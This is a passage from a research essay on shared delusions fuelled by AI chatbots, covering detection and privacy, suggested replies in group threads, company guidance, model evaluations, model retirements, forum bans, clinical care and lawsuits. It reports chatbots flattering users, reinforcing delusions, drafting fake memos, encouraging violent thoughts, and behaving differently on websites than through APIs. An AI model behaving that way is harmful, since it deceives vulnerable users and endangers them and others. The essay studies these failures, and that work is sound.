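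A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. An equally accurate second detector would then keep 567 of the 630 true cases and only about 100 of the false ones, so 85 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But both detectors could easily make the same mistake, such as flagging four friends who are writing a novel about an awakened machine. If half of the false flags survived the second check, only about 10 percent of the remaining flags would be right.

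Human readers are well suited to that check because they make different mistakes from a program. Moore and colleagues reread the 133 messages that their program had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. All of those messages came from people who had reported serious harm, so among ordinary users its flags would probably have been wrong far more often. But reading is slow, and in the example someone would have to check more than 10,000 groups to find 630.

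The harm from a false flag depends on the response to it. If the chatbot becomes a little more careful about agreeing, the novelists may briefly find it dull. If a stranger reads their drafts or their accounts are closed, the harm is much greater. A detector that is right 6 percent of the time might be good enough for making the chatbot more careful, but it clearly isn't good enough for deciding whose drafts to read or whose accounts to close.

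### Who would be wrongly accused

False flags would affect some groups more than others. A small religious community may have its own vocabulary, circulate the same texts, pool its money, discourage doubt and keep some distance from outsiders. Those are five of the six signs, and all of them can be present without a chatbot. In some of the most severe cases in the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude confirmed users as prophets, shamans or chosen ones. Some of those users may have been ill, but in some communities a calling is an accepted part of religious life and so doesn't count as a delusion. A program that has only the text can't reliably tell whether a user belongs to such a community.

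*An Echo Chamber of One* notes that the published cases come overwhelmingly from English-speaking, high-income settings, and Moore and colleagues left out eight logs that were not in English. Detectors built on this material would be based on the least data about people whose ordinary beliefs seem strangest to the designers.

A simpler problem for fiction writers is that a program can't easily tell role-play from belief. Moore and colleagues revised their program many times for this reason, and it still made mistakes. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It reported in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

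A government that wanted to discredit political dissidents could ask a company for its list of groups with shared delusions. Dissidents can resemble such groups because they distrust officials, speak in code, press waverers to stay and make risky plans together, but they may be entirely right that the police are watching them. Even a well-meaning reviewer would have trouble telling the difference, because they would need to find out whether a plot exists before calling the belief in it false.

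### The cost of linking accounts

To recognise Ruth and Daniel as a pair, a company has to know that they know each other. It could work this out from contact lists, shared links or matching text, but it would have to check everybody, since it can't tell in advance which pairs matter. In the example, it would have to map the relationships within a million groups to find 630. If Ruth and Daniel use chatbots from different companies, the companies would also have to share information that identifies the two of them. Many of the people mapped would never have used a chatbot and would be included only because a friend had pasted in their messages.

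Stanford HAI reports that Moore and his colleagues suggest building detection filters into models, though they acknowledge that privacy concerns could prevent this. Their proposal covers one user at a time. Linking accounts to detect a shared case would raise another privacy problem, because warning Daniel about the group would reveal something about Ruth's private conversations.

Aggregate analysis avoids part of this problem. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a model wrote a short description of each relevant conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions into clusters. A model then summarised each cluster, using illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations. The researchers could learn that Claude was confirming people as prophets without learning who those people were. A company could use the same method to find a text or idea suddenly appearing in thousands of conversations,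 and correct the model without singling out any user. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases. With data from several companies, researchers might notice a belief spreading from one chatbot to another.

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not see connections between people. A thousand strangers with the same delusion would have produced much the same cluster as a single community of a thousand believers. Ruth, Daniel and their friend with the pension would probably be too few to form a cluster. The person most likely to notice a group that small is still someone who knows them, such as a sister who hears about the workshop and asks what it is for.

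## What should a chatbot say when several people hold the belief?

A chatbot in a shared thread has to reply before anyone has worked out whether the group is deluded, mistaken or writing fiction. Existing advice covers a single user who may be deluded, and experiments have tested how well chatbots change conspiracy believers' minds in one-on-one conversations. We have to use both to work out what a chatbot should say to several believers in the same thread.

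### Advice for a single user

Suppose Ruth, alone with her chatbot, writes that she has hardly slept because an oil company is watching her house. The usual advice is that the chatbot should neither agree nor argue. It can respond to the fear, which is real whatever its cause, and say once that nothing she has described shows that anyone is watching. It can then ask what she noticed, suggest a way to check, and ask whom she could call that evening. If she mentions suicide or violence, or has gone several nights without sleep and is getting more agitated, the chatbot should direct her to urgent help before discussing the oil company.

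The check should be able to show that Ruth is wrong, and it should not depend on the chatbot. In the experiment with number sequences, people became surer of a wrong guess when they saw only examples that fitted it. If Ruth's evidence is a grey van that parks outside every night, she could ask a neighbour who owns it.

The evidence against arguing with a delusion is limited but fairly consistent. Mehta and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Arnold and Vakhrusheva, note that contradicting delusions is often ineffective. The recorded cases suggest two reasons. Someone who contradicts a delusion may become part of it, since the mother in Kerala decided that relatives who associated with her supposed enemies were part of the plot. The believer may also keep the belief and hide it from the person who objects, as Brooks did when his brother told him to snap out of it.

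Brooks gave up his belief after he asked Gemini a neutral question and got a blunt answer. Plain disagreement can therefore help, at least when the person has asked for an opinion. Repeating it to someone who hasn't asked seems more likely to fail.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) observes that the AI often becomes the object of the delusion as well as the medium in which the person expresses it. A user who thinks the chatbot has awakened might read its denial as something its makers forced it to write. That is another reason for the chatbot to suggest ways to check the belief, and people to talk to, outside the conversation.

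### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2025 guidance is largely consistent with this advice. Under that guidance, ChatGPT should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and respond with empathy to possible signs of delusion. These principles build on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A later revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's release notes.

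The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values that organise the guidance, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage that warns against seeking immediate approval and against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, while leaving the decision to them.

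For Ruth alone, this would mean telling her that the wheel will stop and accepting that she may still spend her own savings on it. The principle is harder to apply to a group, because Daniel's savings may depend on what Ruth decides, and the two might reach different conclusions if they reflected separately. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with difficult cases, such as a thread of friends who disagree about their shared project.

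Two passages in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) come closer to addressing groups. Under the first, if a user seems vulnerable to radicalisation, the model should de-escalate and discourage involvement without lecturing. In the sample reply to someone considering joining the Islamic State, the model describes the organisation, mentions the legal consequences, and suggests talking to a trusted person. This still concerns one user, without the group in the conversation. The second passage forbids messages that manipulate a particular person's political views, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. A magnet wheel isn't a political matter, but Ruth would be making a very similar request if she asked the chatbot to win over their friend Nora by playing on Nora's fear of being left out. The chatbot should refuse that too.

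Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The instructions Anthropic published for Claude in August 2025 were slightly more direct than OpenAI's guidance. If a user showed signs of mania or psychosis, Claude was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs, share its concerns openly without talking down to the person, and suggest speaking to a professional or someone they trusted. The constitution of January 2026 allows for several users in one conversation, some of whom may have authority over matters that others don't. That helps Claude decide whose instructions to follow, but it doesn't cover how to answer when two of the users share a false belief.

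### How models behave in tests

OpenAI reported that 92 percent of replies to prompts related to psychosis followed its rules after an update in October 2025, up from 27 percent before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. The error rates therefore don't represent ordinary conversations, where failures are probably rarer.

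eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that two outside clinicians, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, were less impressed after role-playing patients with the free version of ChatGPT-5. They found that it failed to challenge delusional beliefs. Two people playing a handful of patients can't show how often this happens, but they could react to each reply as a real patient might.

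*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) adapted Spiral-Bench, a test in which one language model plays a user with strange or grandiose ideas and another replies. The 14 opening messages covered topics such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscientific theories, and each conversation ran for 20 turns. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API, the direct connection that programmers use, and through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for behaviours such as pushback, referral to help, sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions.

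On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, it offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo, and later a fake internal response that denied everything. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered more often than it pushed back. The two models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on, which is more useful if the user is getting worse.

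The audit also shows how quickly such results can become outdated. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, but by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website. The two human graders agreed only moderately, and the conversations were short and used no memory of earlier ones. Both models are more than a year old.

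*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* repeated the comparison between website and API with newer models, but tested responses to personal conflicts rather than delusions. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of stories and counted how often each model told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website than through the API. DeepSeek did it in 43 percent of pairs on its website and 82 percent through the API. Testing through the API can therefore make a chatbot look better or worse than the product people use.

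In all of these tests, the chatbot talked with one person at a time. The tests therefore can't show whether a model that disagrees with a lone believer would still do so when a second believer agrees with the first, or whether a doubter in the thread would make the model more honest.

### Can a chatbot argue people out of a false belief?

The best evidence that a chatbot can weaken a belief comes from people with conspiracy beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot, which the researchers presented as neutral, then answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which is a lot for a short conversation, and the effect was still there two months later.

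In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why this worked. They recruited 2,193 American adults, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at an average of about 81. The first study used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

| Study | What the participant got | Average fall in belief (points) |
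|---|---|---|
| 1 | The standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | A chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | A warning that the chatbot would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| 1 | A chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | The standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
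| 2 | A conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot without them still told people their theory was false, but supported this with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. The other variations in the first study may still matter somewhat, because the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points.

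The standard conversation reduced belief by about half a standard deviation in the first study. In the second, it reduced belief by 0.88 standard deviations more than the unrelated conversation did. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale in the second study, 23 percent ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 percent after the unrelated one.

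Warmth made no visible difference to how much belief fell. The chatbot told only to inform built much less rapport than the standard one but reduced belief about as much. Across the conversations, belief fell more when the first reply contained more evidence and sources, while a friendlier tone was not associated with a larger fall. These findings need not contradict the advice to acknowledge a deluded person's distress, which has a different purpose. The participants were not in a crisis, and nobody needed to persuade them to sleep or call a relative. A kind reply may keep a frightened person in the conversation long enough to accept help, even if it has no effect on the belief.

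### From private volunteers to a watching group

These results probably apply better to recipients than to inducers. The participants mostly believed things they had heard or read, and such beliefs can change with better evidence. A delusion by definition resists such evidence, but a recipient may believe the claim only because they trusted the inducer. Daniel may therefore respond to facts about magnets much as the volunteers did, even if Ruth does not. This is an inference, since the experiments did not recruit people with shared delusions.

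The chatbots in the experiments also had instructions to counter the belief and had never supported it, whereas Ruth's chatbot has praised the wheel for weeks. A chatbot's earlier messages shape its later ones, so in an old thread it may not produce the counterarguments. Even if it does, Ruth can quote its earlier replies against it.

In the second study, Costello and colleagues asked participants whether friends or relatives had told them that they agreed with the theory. The conversation's effect on belief did not shrink reliably as that agreement increased. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated one did. That is little more than half the average effect of about 13 points, so social support may have protected the belief somewhat, but the study was too small to establish this.

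But participants rated their belief on a private screen without those friends present, and no one they knew would find out if they changed their minds. In a shared thread, Daniel would have to give up on the wheel in front of Ruth, who might feel betrayed. Participants who had found earlier counterarguments weak also changed their beliefs less, which is discouraging for a group that has already dismissed an engineer.

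Presenting the conversation as a debate did no visible harm, but this is only partly reassuring because the participants were debating a machine and could lose to it in private.

### One thread and three replies

Suppose that, in the thread where Nora says the wheel is slowing down, Ruth and Daniel are about to rent a workshop. Ruth writes that they have both watched the wheel for hours and that Daniel's own chatbot agrees with them, and she asks the thread's chatbot to settle the matter.

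A sycophantic chatbot might write: "You've both put remarkable care into this, and two observers rarely make the same mistake. Nora may be noticing normal variation in the speed." This sounds friendly to everyone, but it gives Ruth and Daniel another endorsement to quote and explains away the only correct observation in the thread. Nora now has to contradict the chatbot as well as her two friends.

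A confrontational chatbot might write, "Nora is right. Perpetual motion is impossible, and Ruth and Daniel are showing signs of delusional thinking." The physics is correct, but the chatbot has diagnosed two people from a few messages, in front of a friend. They may well defend each other before they think about the wheel. Ruth may also blame Nora, who only wanted to talk about the wheel's speed and now appears to have called her friends ill.

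A careful reply could go like this:

> "This wheel can't run forever. The magnets pull it forward on one part of each turn and hold it back on another, so over a full turn they add no energy. I was wrong to call it a discovery, and another chatbot that has read the same notes isn't a separate check. You can test this without me by giving the wheel one push and filming it, without touching it again, until it stops. Before you start, could each of you write down what you expect and what would change your mind? I'd wait for the result before paying for the workshop."

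Nobody has tested this reply on a group. Its first two sentences follow the conspiracy experiments by giving a specific reason for disagreeing. The film gives all three friends evidence that doesn't come from a chatbot. The written predictions should make it harder to explain the result away, though a determined believer could still blame the result on the bearings.

The reply treats the question as settled because it is. A chatbot that tried to be fair by listing arguments for both sides would mislead Ruth and Daniel and leave Nora on her own. An even-handed answer would be right if the friends were arguing about which colour to paint the workshop or whether they would enjoy running a business together.

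### Saving face and protecting the doubter

The chatbot admits its error partly to help Ruth save face. If it takes responsibility for its earlier praise, she can say that it misled her, which is easier than saying that she fooled her friends. The admission is also true, and it weakens her trust in the source of the belief. A failed test alone might not do that, as Dorothy Martin's case suggests.

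Nora needs a different kind of protection. The chatbot could support her against the majority, as the truthful partner did in Asch's experiment, but if it declares her right, the others may blame her for turning it against them. The careful reply therefore supports her observation without mentioning her. It also doesn't ask her to defend herself, because that would make her face the majority again. If Ruth and Daniel start to mock her, the chatbot could write that a doubt is useful to anyone about to spend money, then return to the test. This advice is also untested, and a group that notices the chatbot avoiding Nora's name may guess why.

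People outside the thread may also come to believe something because the chatbot said it, since Ruth can send a screenshot of any sentence to the forty people on the magnet forum. A reply that opens with praise and reaches the problem in its third paragraph is easy to crop so that only the praise shows, so the careful reply puts its conclusion first. Within the thread, Daniel may believe in the wheel mainly because Ruth does, and she may take his belief as confirmation of hers. They would both be embarrassed if the chatbot told them this, but they may discover it themselves if they write down their predictions separately before reading each other's.

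### When to suggest a private talk

Most disagreements about the wheel can stay in the thread, where everybody sees the same answer. Private conversations would bring back the risk, shown in the test with paired quarrels, that the chatbot tells each side it is right. They could also create secrets, and Ruth might later ask the chatbot in the thread what Nora had told it in private. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec the model should not reveal private information when it uses what it knows about a user. The rule is sensible, but it is safer if the chatbot never has that information.

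A private talk makes sense when the subject is a person rather than the wheel. If Daniel writes that he hasn't slept since Thursday, or seems afraid to disagree with Ruth, discussing his health in front of the group could humiliate him. The chatbot could tell everyone it's a good time to stop for the night, and suggest that anyone who is struggling call a friend or doctor outside the project. It shouldn't suggest that Daniel confide in Ruth, who shares the belief.

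This changes when someone's life is in danger. If Daniel mentions suicide, or the group plans to confront the engineer with a weapon, the chatbot should respond in the thread at once and give the number for emergency services or a crisis line. Embarrassment matters less then, and Nora might be the only one who will call. The chatbot can't check whether anyone has called. In one conversation from Kirgis and colleagues' audit, the simulated user claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital, while still typing, and GPT-5 accepted each claim. In a real thread, the chatbot could ask Nora to phone Daniel and stay on the line until somebody is with him.

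## What can companies, platforms, clinicians and families do about a group?

A good reply in the thread works only while Ruth and Daniel are reading it. Other measures change the links that keep a shared belief going. A company can weaken a person's link to a chatbot, and a forum's owner can cut the links between believers. Clinicians, relatives and support groups mostly try to restore the group's contact with outsiders, which a ban or a sudden product change may damage. Almost all the evidence on these measures comes from single users or from communities without a chatbot.

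### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model behind most of the recorded cases, from ChatGPT for most users. People protested immediately, and OpenAI restored access within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts during that period. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grief into a protest about users' rights, but the study found only that the two kinds of language tended to occur together.

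OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. If that share refers to the roughly 900 million weekly users at the time, about 900,000 people were still choosing it.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 2.3 percent of those with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. But people used the hashtag to demand that the model be kept, so those who had already moved on had little reason to use it.

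Many users tried to move their companions to another product. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* describes their search before the final retirement. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that many Reddit users regard a companion as separate from the software it runs on. They transfer its "essence" by copying character descriptions, chat logs and saved memories. One user had moved a companion from GPT to the app Kindroid, and another had partly revived one on Gemini. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes members of a Reddit community sharing ways to preserve a persona through model updates. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the chatbot often seems to suggest the move.

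People who rebuild a lost companion elsewhere are not always satisfied with the copy. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) covers users in China who lost companions during a change in regulation. Of those who rebuilt them, one felt that the companion had returned, while another was distressed that its manner had changed.

GPT-4o's withdrawal is weak evidence about what happens when believers are separated from their chatbot. The first removal lasted only days, and after both removals people could still talk to ChatGPT on a newer model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the retired models stayed available to programmers through the API. The version that ChatGPT had used left the API four days later, but an older one remained, and some customised chatbots kept GPT-4o for longer. Nobody measured what users believed before and after, and someone who quietly gave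 up a false belief is unlikely to have posted about it under #keep4o. Spiralist activity fell after the final retirement, but many accounts stayed active. The believers also kept in touch with each other, and the protest gave some of them a common cause.

### What a sudden change can do to users

Taking away a companion chatbot can hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 times a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship, including GPT-4o's removal. For 19 of them, it compared Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change with those from the two weeks after, about 7 million in total. On average, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10 percent, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by 11.5 percent, though the uncertainty range for suicidal language includes no change. If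 20 in every 1,000 posts had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5 percent rise in the odds would bring that to about 22. Suicidal language rose much more when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself.

These figures describe what communities wrote, not how many people became ill. The researchers also mostly selected changes that had provoked complaints, so others may do less harm.

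Loneliness rose more when a company offered no practical help with the transition. Such help, as Do and colleagues define it, includes conversation exports, continued access to an old model and ways to move a companion. These are also the easiest ways for someone with a false belief to take it to the next chatbot. Mental health resources, which Do and colleagues also count as support, might ease the loss without preserving the belief. This is an inference, because the study did not separate believers from other users.

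### Limits on memory, time and customised chatbots

A company can also restrict the chatbot without removing it. A memory limit should help by keeping old claims out of new conversations. Some of the users Lopez studied said ChatGPT's memory of past chats helped their personas emerge. But a user can paste a saved persona into an empty conversation, and members of a group can share what their own chatbots have stored. If Ruth's chatbot no longer has the wheel in its memory, Daniel can send her a summary from his.

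Time limits have a similar weakness. The companion app Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day before it barred them from open-ended chats. Such a limit might help someone who has been awake with a chatbot for two nights. But if it applies to each account separately, Daniel can continue when Ruth's time runs out and send her the replies.

ChatGPT can also switch to another model when a conversation becomes sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user chose. The head of ChatGPT confirmed this in September 2025, according to Wu. The switch can produce a more careful reply without ending the conversation. However, some users in a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues thought such replies were the standard chatbot interrupting. A group that thinks this way can dismiss a correct answer because they believe it came from the standard chatbot.

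Limits on customised chatbots look more promising for a leader with followers, because the followers all use the same instructions and one change reaches everybody. The company could delete the lines that present the wheel as proven, or take the chatbot offline, as Character.AI has done with individual personas over copyright while keeping the rest of its service running. Ruth could still publish her instructions for use with another company's model, though some followers would probably not bother to set it up. No study appears to have tested whether any of these limits weakens a shared belief.

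### Closing the group's forum

The best evidence on cutting links between believers comes from banned online communities. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two that left Reddit for their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum of Trump supporters that had also spread Pizzagate. Neither group was a case of shared delusion or was built around a chatbot.

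The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. The table shows the estimated change at the time of the move, and that change as a percentage of the daily average before the move.

| Measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 14,416 fewer (−55%) | 2,651 fewer (−73%) |
| Active users per day | 4,774 fewer (−65%) | 777 fewer (−116%) |
| Newcomers per day | 78 fewer (−30%) | 215 fewer (−150%) |
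| Daily posts per active user | 1.1 more (+31%) | 7.4 more (+123%) |
| Share of toxic posts among those about the group's favourite targets | 0.9 points higher (+42%) | No significant change |

Two of the decreases exceed 100 percent because r/Incels had been growing quickly, so it lost more than its average for the previous four months.

The members who remained after the bans posted more often, mainly because the most active users were the ones who moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 people who used the same name on r/The_Donald and its new website. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, but a typical one posted about 43 percent less after the move. The bans made both communities smaller and slower to attract newcomers. One also became more hostile, though its toxicity declined slowly after an initial jump.

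Conspiracy groups may survive a ban better than other groups. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that waves of users moved to the rival site Voat after Reddit banned its Pizzagate forum in 2016 and its QAnon forums in 2018. Voat already had several QAnon communities by 2018, which may have mattered as much as the strength of the newcomers' belief. A busy new forum also does not prove that the old members moved there. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that activity on the new site does not always match talk about moving, and its data could not track individuals.

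There seems to be no study of banning a forum for people who believe in awakened AI. A ban would probably reduce the number of newcomers and remove many seeds, since Reddit deletes a banned forum's old posts. It would probably also strengthen the remaining members' belief that they are being persecuted. Some companion users already describe the companies as enemies who are tearing their companions apart, and Lopez saw people keep posting after ordinary forums had removed their messages. Each member would also still have a chatbot that may continue to affirm the belief every day.

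Reddit can quarantine a forum instead of banning it. A quarantine hides the forum from search results and the front page and shows visitors a warning. Fewer newcomers would find the forum, but relatives and former believers could still write there. This seems a better first step when members are harming nobody else. A ban makes more sense if they plan violence, harass people or urge each other to stop taking medication. In both cases the platform should say which conduct broke its rules, because it is harder for members to see a rule against harassment as an attack on machines they believe have awakened.

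### What clinicians can do

No trial appears to have tested a treatment for several people who share a false belief with a chatbot. The advice here is extrapolated from older cases of shared delusion and from cases involving individual chatbot users.

If Ruth and Daniel come to a clinic together, the doctor should interview them separately. In a joint interview, the more confident one may answer for both, and neither can admit a doubt without the other hearing it. The doctor can ask each of them how they first heard about the discovery, what they have seen for themselves, and what they would lose if it proved false. Daniel may have doubted the wheel for weeks but kept quiet because Ruth was so happy.

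The doctor can also ask Ruth and Daniel for their chat logs, preferably whole conversations instead of screenshots. Time stamps may show several nights without sleep. The order of the messages may show whether Ruth or the chatbot first called the wheel a discovery, and when Daniel began to repeat it. Logs also help the doctor judge danger. Futurism reports that when users in the research by Moore and colleagues expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged them in 16.7 percent of instances and encouraged or assisted them in 33.3 percent. A doctor who reads only the patient's messages would miss that encouragement. Ruth may refuse to share her logs. If she does share them, the doctor still needs her permission to discuss them with Daniel.

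Each person needs a separate diagnosis and risk assessment. Ruth may be manic and need medication, while Daniel is healthy but mistaken. They may unite against the clinic if the doctor treats both as ill, but Ruth may go home in danger if the doctor treats her as merely mistaken. Each risk assessment should cover sleep, drugs, physical illness, suicidal thoughts, threats to others and any plan to spend savings. If the doctor recommends separating Daniel from Ruth, the doctor should also recommend separating him from his chatbot.

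### Relatives and support groups

Ruth's sister will probably notice the problem before any doctor does. She can keep in touch without agreeing, and meet the members one at a time, starting with whoever seems least certain, perhaps Nora, who already has doubts. She can also ask for less than giving up the belief, such as waiting for the film of the wheel before anyone pays rent on the workshop. If someone is in danger, helping that person comes first, however firmly they believe.

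Secretly deleting Ruth's persona would probably backfire. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to restore the companion, and one described the attempts as an addiction. They conclude that people find more closure when they end the relationship themselves, although their table lists repeated attempts at repair after those endings too. One married man who had uninstalled his companion for his family's sake wrote that he felt broken. Lopez suggests archiving the persona as a compromise when the user knows the relationship is unhealthy but still cares about the character. This could make leaving easier, but nobody has reported how well it works.

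Friends can help by not humiliating someone who is coming out of a delusion. When James recognised himself in the newspaper story about Brooks, he sent it to friends who had known about his project but not how deeply he was involved. Michigan Public reports that they answered one by one with sympathy.

James and Brooks now moderate the support group of the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded in 2025. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, members are online at all hours on a Discord server, so someone tempted to return to a chatbot can write to a person instead. The group also holds four video meetings a week. Supporters of AI personas trolled early versions of the group, and it now vets applicants. Friends and relatives can join, as well as people recovering from their own delusions (WAER, 2026). This could matter a great deal for a group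 like Ruth's, because her sister could join while Ruth still believes in the wheel.

The only evidence that the support group helps is anecdotal. Moderators and members told Futurism that it had kept several people from having a breakdown, though it does not claim to offer therapy. Nobody has compared its members with similar people who did not join, and those it failed to help may have left without saying so. A support group also has its own shared explanations. If members assume that a chatbot caused every episode, someone with untreated bipolar disorder might stop looking for other causes. No such case has been reported, and referring people to doctors would reduce the risk.

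The table compares the usual approach to one user with what a group seems to require.

| | One user | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Interrupt the feedback loop and treat any illness | Do the same for each member, and stop members from convincing each other again |
| First contact | A trusted friend or relative, or a doctor if there is danger | The least certain member, unless another member is in danger |
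| Main risk | The user hides the belief or rebuilds the persona elsewhere | Members unite against outsiders or turn on the doubter |
| Evidence | Case reports, chat logs and reactions to product changes | Older shared delusions and banned communities; no trial of a group with a chatbot |

### Lawsuits and official action

By February 2026, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. This count is from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), which also links the lawsuits to the model's retirement. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced the retirement.

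More lawsuits have followed. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT allegedly stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man who says the chatbot deepened delusions he already had. On 16 October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to mental health. Brooks has also sued OpenAI. These are allegations, and courts will find causation as hard to establish as researchers have.

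Governments have also begun to act. California passed the first American safety rules for chatbots, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Researchers who studied 19 users' logs want lawmakers to treat the alignment of chatbots as a public health issue. Their proposals, listed in Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'*, include clear rules for what happens when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence. Such rules would not protect a group member who mentions violence only to friends and never to a chatbot.

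### A person harmed through another user

The people at the centre of the Alabama and California suits talked to ChatGPT themselves. Would the company owe Daniel anything if he had never used a chatbot, but had read Ruth's screenshots and lost his savings on the workshop?

Product safety offers an argument in Daniel's favour. A carmaker may have to compensate a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes, even though the pedestrian didn't buy the car. Companies know that users show chatbot replies to other people, so harm to someone like Daniel is foreseeable. But the cases differ because Ruth chose which replies to show him, left out her questions and added her own persuasion. Daniel could also have asked an engineer. If companies were liable whenever a shared screenshot led to harm, they might make chatbots refuse to discuss unproven ideas, or start monitoring what users do with the replies.

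The company's responsibility for Daniel's loss should depend on how much of the persuasion came from its product. If Daniel takes his doubts to Ruth's customised chatbot, he is a user too, and the company hosts the chatbot that misleads him. He is also a user in a shared thread, even if he only reads it. If he only sees a screenshot, his connection to the company is usually much weaker. But Brooks's chatbot drafted business plans that included jobs for his friends. If Ruth's chatbot wrote an investment proposal addressed to Daniel, the company could hardly claim that his loss was unforeseeable.

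The company might also owe Daniel a correction once it learned of the error. It could add a warning to any conversation Ruth had shared by link, and the chatbot could advise her to tell everyone who had seen its praise that the praise was wrong. Neither step requires the company to identify or monitor Daniel.

This argument is about what would be fair, not about current law. Daniel would also have a practical difficulty in court, because he would need Ruth's logs to show what the chatbot wrote. She may be unwell, and she may also be the person he has the clearer claim against.
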